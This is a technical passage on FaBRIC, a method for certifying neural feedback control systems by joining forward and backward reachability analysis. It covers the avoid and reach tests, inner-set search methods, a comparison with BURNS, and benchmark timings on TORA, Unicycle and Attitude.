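FaBRIC (Forward and Backward Reachability Integration for Certification) analyses the first part of the time horizon forward from the initial set and the last part backward from the obstacle or goal, then compares the sets where the two parts meet. The scheme in the previous section instead runs both analyses over the same time steps. Akinwande, Katz, Kochenderfer and Barrett outlined the idea behind FaBRIC in January 2026, under the name FaBRe, in *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems*. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* presented the full method and its experiments in March.

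In FaBRIC, the forward part helps the backward part only by reducing the number of backward steps. The forward sets do not serve as relaxation domains, because the backward part uses DRiPy, which starts from the operating domain and refines it without using the initial set.

### The avoid test

Let the horizon be τ = f + b steps, with f forward steps and b backward steps. As before, F(t) is an outer bound on the states the system can occupy at time t, and Eₖ is an outer bound on the states k steps away from the obstacle T, with E₀ = T. The system is safe over the whole horizon if

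- F(t) does not intersect T for any t from 0 to f, and
- F(f) does not intersect any of the sets E₀, E₁, …, E_b.

To see why, suppose the system enters the obstacle at some time h ≤ τ. If h ≤ f, its state at that time would lie in both F(h) and T, which the first condition rules out. If h > f, let k = h − f. At time f the system would be k steps from the obstacle, so its state would lie in both F(f) and Eₖ, which the second condition rules out.

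F(f) must miss more than E_b, because the system can reach the obstacle in fewer than b steps. Suppose the system moves left by 1 at each step and the obstacle is [0, 0.5]. The set three steps away is [3, 3.5]. A system between 1 and 1.2 at time f is outside that set but enters the obstacle one step later.

In the running example, suppose the system starts between 5 and 8 and the horizon is three steps. The forward sets are F(1) = [2.5, 4] and F(2) = [1.25, 2]. With two forward steps and one backward step, F(2) must miss the one-step set. BReach-LP's bound on that set ends at 1.5, so the test fails, but DRIP's second pass moves the end to 1.1 and the test succeeds. With one forward step and two backward steps, F(1) must also miss the two-step set. ReBReach-LP's bound ends at 2.31 and passes, while HyBReach-LP's ends at 2.58 and does not. The true sets would pass with either split, so the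 split affects only how much error the proof can tolerate. (Forward analysis alone would also prove safety here, because the ReLU is always active.)

As in ordinary backward analysis, one sequence of b steps covers every collision time from f + 1 to τ. We can reuse this sequence for another initial set and repeat only the forward part.

The disadvantage is that the proof relies entirely on forward analysis up to time f. The ground robot can pass its obstacle on either side, so the forward boxes cover the obstacle while the robot goes by. If that happens before time f, the first condition fails no matter how good the backward sets are. One could then check those overlaps by stepping backward inside the forward sets, as in the previous section, but FaBRIC does not include this.

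The guarantee also requires the system to stay in DRiPy's operating domain from time f onward, which is a weaker requirement than for a purely backward proof. In the Unicycle benchmark, the printed domain excludes the car's initial speed, but with a split, the backward part needs the car to be in the domain only for the last few steps.

### The reach test and disturbances

A controller may also have to bring the system to a goal. To verify this, FaBRIC needs *inner* sets, which contain only states that are certain to reach the goal. Let W_b be an inner set for b steps. If F(f) lies entirely inside W_b, every trajectory from the initial set is in the goal at time τ.

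Disturbances widen the difference between inner and outer sets. Suppose a disturbance between −0.1 and 0.1 is added to the next state in the running example. A state can then reach [−0.5, 0.5] in one step if it lies in [−0.6, 1.2], but it is certain to do so only if it lies in [−0.4, 0.8]. The outer set used for an obstacle must therefore contain all of [−0.6, 1.2], while the inner set used for a goal must lie within [−0.4, 0.8].

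The January outline defined only the second kind of predecessor, the states that are certain to reach the target, and used it for both obstacles and goals. Under that definition, a state at 1.1 would count as safe even though some disturbances push it into the obstacle. The March paper corrected the definition. The outline's bounds already covered the right states because its optimisation problem allowed for any disturbance that leads to the target.

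### Finding inner sets

Akinwande and colleagues find inner sets by guessing and checking. They start from DRiPy's outer set for the goal, propose a box inside it, and run a forward analysis from that box. If the resulting outer bound on the next states lies inside the goal, every state in the box is certain to reach the goal. To go back several steps, they can repeat the process with the box as the new goal.

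They propose boxes in three ways:

- **SHARP** shrinks the outer box toward its centre, with a separate factor for each dimension, and searches for the largest factors that pass the forward check. Each attempt requires another forward analysis.
- **CRISP** samples points throughout the outer set and keeps those whose next states all lie in the goal. It then finds the largest box inside the convex hull of these points.
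- **CLEAN** uses the same samples but finds the largest box that contains none of the failures. This suits sets with holes, which CRISP's convex hull would fill in. The search requires binary variables for every failed sample, so it can take much longer.

If a box from CRISP or CLEAN fails the forward check, it becomes the new search region, and the method tries again up to ten times. As in guided partitioning, unlucky samples can waste time or produce a small set, but they cannot produce a false certificate.

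A tighter outer set also helps to find a larger inner one. In the running example without disturbances, the true set is [−0.5, 1]. SHARP keeps the centre of the box it starts from, so if it starts from BReach-LP's [−0.5, 1.5], it has to shrink the box to [0, 1] and loses a third of the true set. If it starts from DRIP's fourth-pass bound, [−0.5, 1.006], it can keep about [−0.494, 1]. CRISP can move the centre, so it can come close to the true set from either starting point.

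### The comparison with BURNS

The main earlier method for nonlinear plants is BURNS (Sidrane and Tumova, 2026), which adapts robustness analysis for image classifiers. A robustness proof finds a region around an image in which the classifier's answer cannot change. BURNS samples a state that reaches the goal and uses a mixed-integer program to find the nearest state that might miss it. Every state closer than that must reach the goal. In the running example, if the sample is 0.4, the nearest state at which the loop starts to miss the goal is 1, so BURNS would return the states within 0.6 of the sample, [−0.2, 1]. Repeating this from other samples and joining the results gives a larger set, which need not be convex.

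Akinwande and colleagues reimplemented BURNS and computed inner sets five steps before the goal. These are the volumes and times for the medium-sized controllers:

| System | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.000635 in 33 s | 0.0000185 in 7 s | 0.000382 in 9 s | 0.0000024 in 7 s |
| Unicycle | No volume in 1,524 s | 0.0059 in 126 s | 0.034 in 117 s | 0.015 in 36 s |
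| Attitude | Failed | 0.00013 in 18,528 s | 0.00067 in 5,724 s | 0.00045 in 14,280 s |

Larger volumes are better here. BURNS found the largest sets on TORA, 1.2 to 1.7 times the size of CRISP's across the three controllers, but took about four times as long. It found no usable sets on the other two systems.

On Attitude, BURNS had trouble finding states that reach the goal because it samples the whole six-dimensional operating domain. Even with 50 million samples, only about 84 would fall in a region as large as the goal. CRISP and CLEAN sample only the outer set, which is far smaller than the domain.

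Sidrane and Tumova prove that the BURNS construction is sound, so the March paper understates it by describing its own sets as certified and those from BURNS as only assumed to be correct. But the proof relies on finding the true minimum distance. If the solver stops early and the method uses the best state found so far, the nearest failure could be closer than that state, and the set could include states that miss the goal. A separate forward check would catch this error.

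The inner sets are small, even for CRISP. Its TORA set has about 0.2% of the goal's volume, which makes it roughly a fifth as wide on average over the four dimensions. The true sets may be small too, and the experiment does not show how much CRISP missed. The size matters because the reach test succeeds only if the whole forward set fits inside the inner set.

In *Goal-Reaching Control Synthesis for Neural Network Control Systems via Backward Reachability*, Zhang, Winn and colleagues (2025) also compute inner sets for nonlinear plants. They represent the network's graph as a union of constrained zonotopes and use the resulting sets to choose control sequences that reach a goal.

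### Timings on the three benchmarks

Akinwande and colleagues compared FaBRIC with the forward method it uses for its first part, run over the whole horizon. This method encodes the network and enclosures of the plant as mixed-integer programs. For the backward part, they used refined DRiPy sets for the avoid property and CRISP for the reach property. They split the horizon as follows:

- TORA: 15 forward steps and 5 backward
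- Unicycle: 47 forward and 3 backward
- Attitude: 8 forward and 2 backward

A single forward-only run can check both properties, while FaBRIC needs a different backward run for each. The last column below adds its two times, all in seconds:

| System and controller | Forward only | FaBRIC, reach | FaBRIC, avoid | FaBRIC, sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA, small | 2.0 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 17.3 |
| TORA, medium | 2.2 | 10.1 | 6.6 | 16.7 |
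| TORA, large | 3.3 | 16.7 | 8.9 | 25.6 |
| Unicycle, small | 1,303 | 281 | 292 | 573 |
| Unicycle, medium | 1,158 | 261 | 260 | 521 |
| Unicycle, large | 2,928 | 385 | 409 | 793 |
| Attitude, small | 6,980 | 8,365 | 4,001 | 12,366 |
| Attitude, medium | 5,823 | 7,350 | 3,459 | 10,808 |
| Attitude, large | 7,223 | 10,659 | 4,182 | 14,841 |

On Unicycle, FaBRIC was 4.4 to 7.6 times faster than forward analysis when checking either the reach or the avoid property alone, and 2.2 to 3.7 times faster when checking both. On TORA, it was slower for either property, and checking both took about eight times as long. On Attitude, it was about 1.7 times faster for the avoid property but slower for the reach property, and checking both took roughly twice as long.

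The sums may overstate FaBRIC's running time, because both tests begin with the same forward steps and an implementation could compute them once. If the published times each include those steps, sharing them would reduce the totals. The total for the medium Unicycle controller would then be between 261 and 521 seconds. Sharing cannot make FaBRIC faster than the forward-only run on TORA or Attitude, where checking the reach property alone takes longer than that run.

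### Where the Unicycle saving comes from

The saving on Unicycle is surprisingly large, given that FaBRIC still analyses 47 of the 50 steps forward. For the small controller, those 47 steps and the three backward steps together took less than 300 seconds, while 50 forward steps took 1,303 seconds. If both runs handled the first 47 steps the same way, the last three must have taken more than three quarters of the forward-only time.

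This is possible because the forward method encodes several steps in one symbolic problem, and solving time can rise steeply with each extra step. FaBRIC's forward part consisted of four symbolic runs of ten steps and one of seven. A forward-only analysis with five runs of ten steps would extend the last run from seven steps to ten.

Akinwande and colleagues do not report how the forward-only run was divided, so part of the saving may come from using shorter symbolic runs rather than from the backward analysis. A forward-only run with the last three steps in a separate problem would help distinguish the two effects. It might be just as fast as the combined analysis, although the extra box between the runs could make the forward sets too loose for the proof.

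The forward-only baseline is also only one forward method, and others may be much faster. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, give results for the competition versions of these benchmarks. Three tools, CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach, verified Unicycle in 8 to 16 seconds by propagating sets through the network and plant instead of solving mixed-integer programs. The competition uses the same initial set and a ten-second horizon, and its controller has as many neurons as FaBRIC's medium one. But the controller and goal are different, and the competition models the plant in continuous time.

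The gap on Attitude is even larger, with the same three tools taking 3 to 6 seconds, but that comparison means little because the competition's initial set has a billionth of the volume of the one in the FaBRIC experiments. Set propagation usually gives looser bounds than mixed-integer programs, so these tools might not be able to prove FaBRIC's versions of the properties. Nobody seems to have tested these tools and FaBRIC on the same problems, or independently replicated FaBRIC's timings.

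### Why backward steps cost more, and how to choose the split

A backward step's optimisation problem contains the same encodings of the network and plant as a forward step's, plus the condition that the next state lies in the target. The backward step must also search a much larger set of states. In Unicycle, forward analysis starts from a box 0.05 wide in each position coordinate, while DRiPy starts from a domain 24 wide. Far more ReLUs can switch between active and inactive over the whole domain than over a small box, where many stay fixed and need no binary variable.

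DRiPy then repeats the computation to refine its domain, and the reach property also requires searching for inner sets and checking them with forward analysis. On TORA with the small controller, computing the five-step outer set took 5.2 seconds in the separate DRiPy experiment. That is most of the 6.4 seconds FaBRIC took for the avoid property, and more than twice as long as the entire forward-only run took.

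For this reason, Akinwande and colleagues kept at least 75% of each horizon in the forward part. They chose the splits by hand and left automatic selection to future work. They reported only one split per benchmark, so the experiments do not show how much the times depend on the split, or whether a different one would have made FaBRIC worthwhile on TORA or for the reach property on Attitude.

Choosing a good split is difficult because it affects both the running time and whether the proof succeeds. More forward steps give the forward sets more time to grow, while more backward steps give the outer sets more time to grow and usually shrink the inner ones. How quickly the sets grow or shrink depends on the system. In a contracting system, forward errors shrink and backward errors grow, which favours a late meeting time.

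We could build the forward and backward sequences gradually, extending whichever currently takes less computation by one step at a time until together they cover the horizon, and then run the test. If the sets overlap, we can move the meeting time by one step by computing only one more forward or backward step, because the sets already computed remain valid. This is easiest with concrete analysis. With symbolic analysis, adding a step means solving a larger problem, and how long that takes is hard to predict, as DRiPy's uneven times on Unicycle showed.
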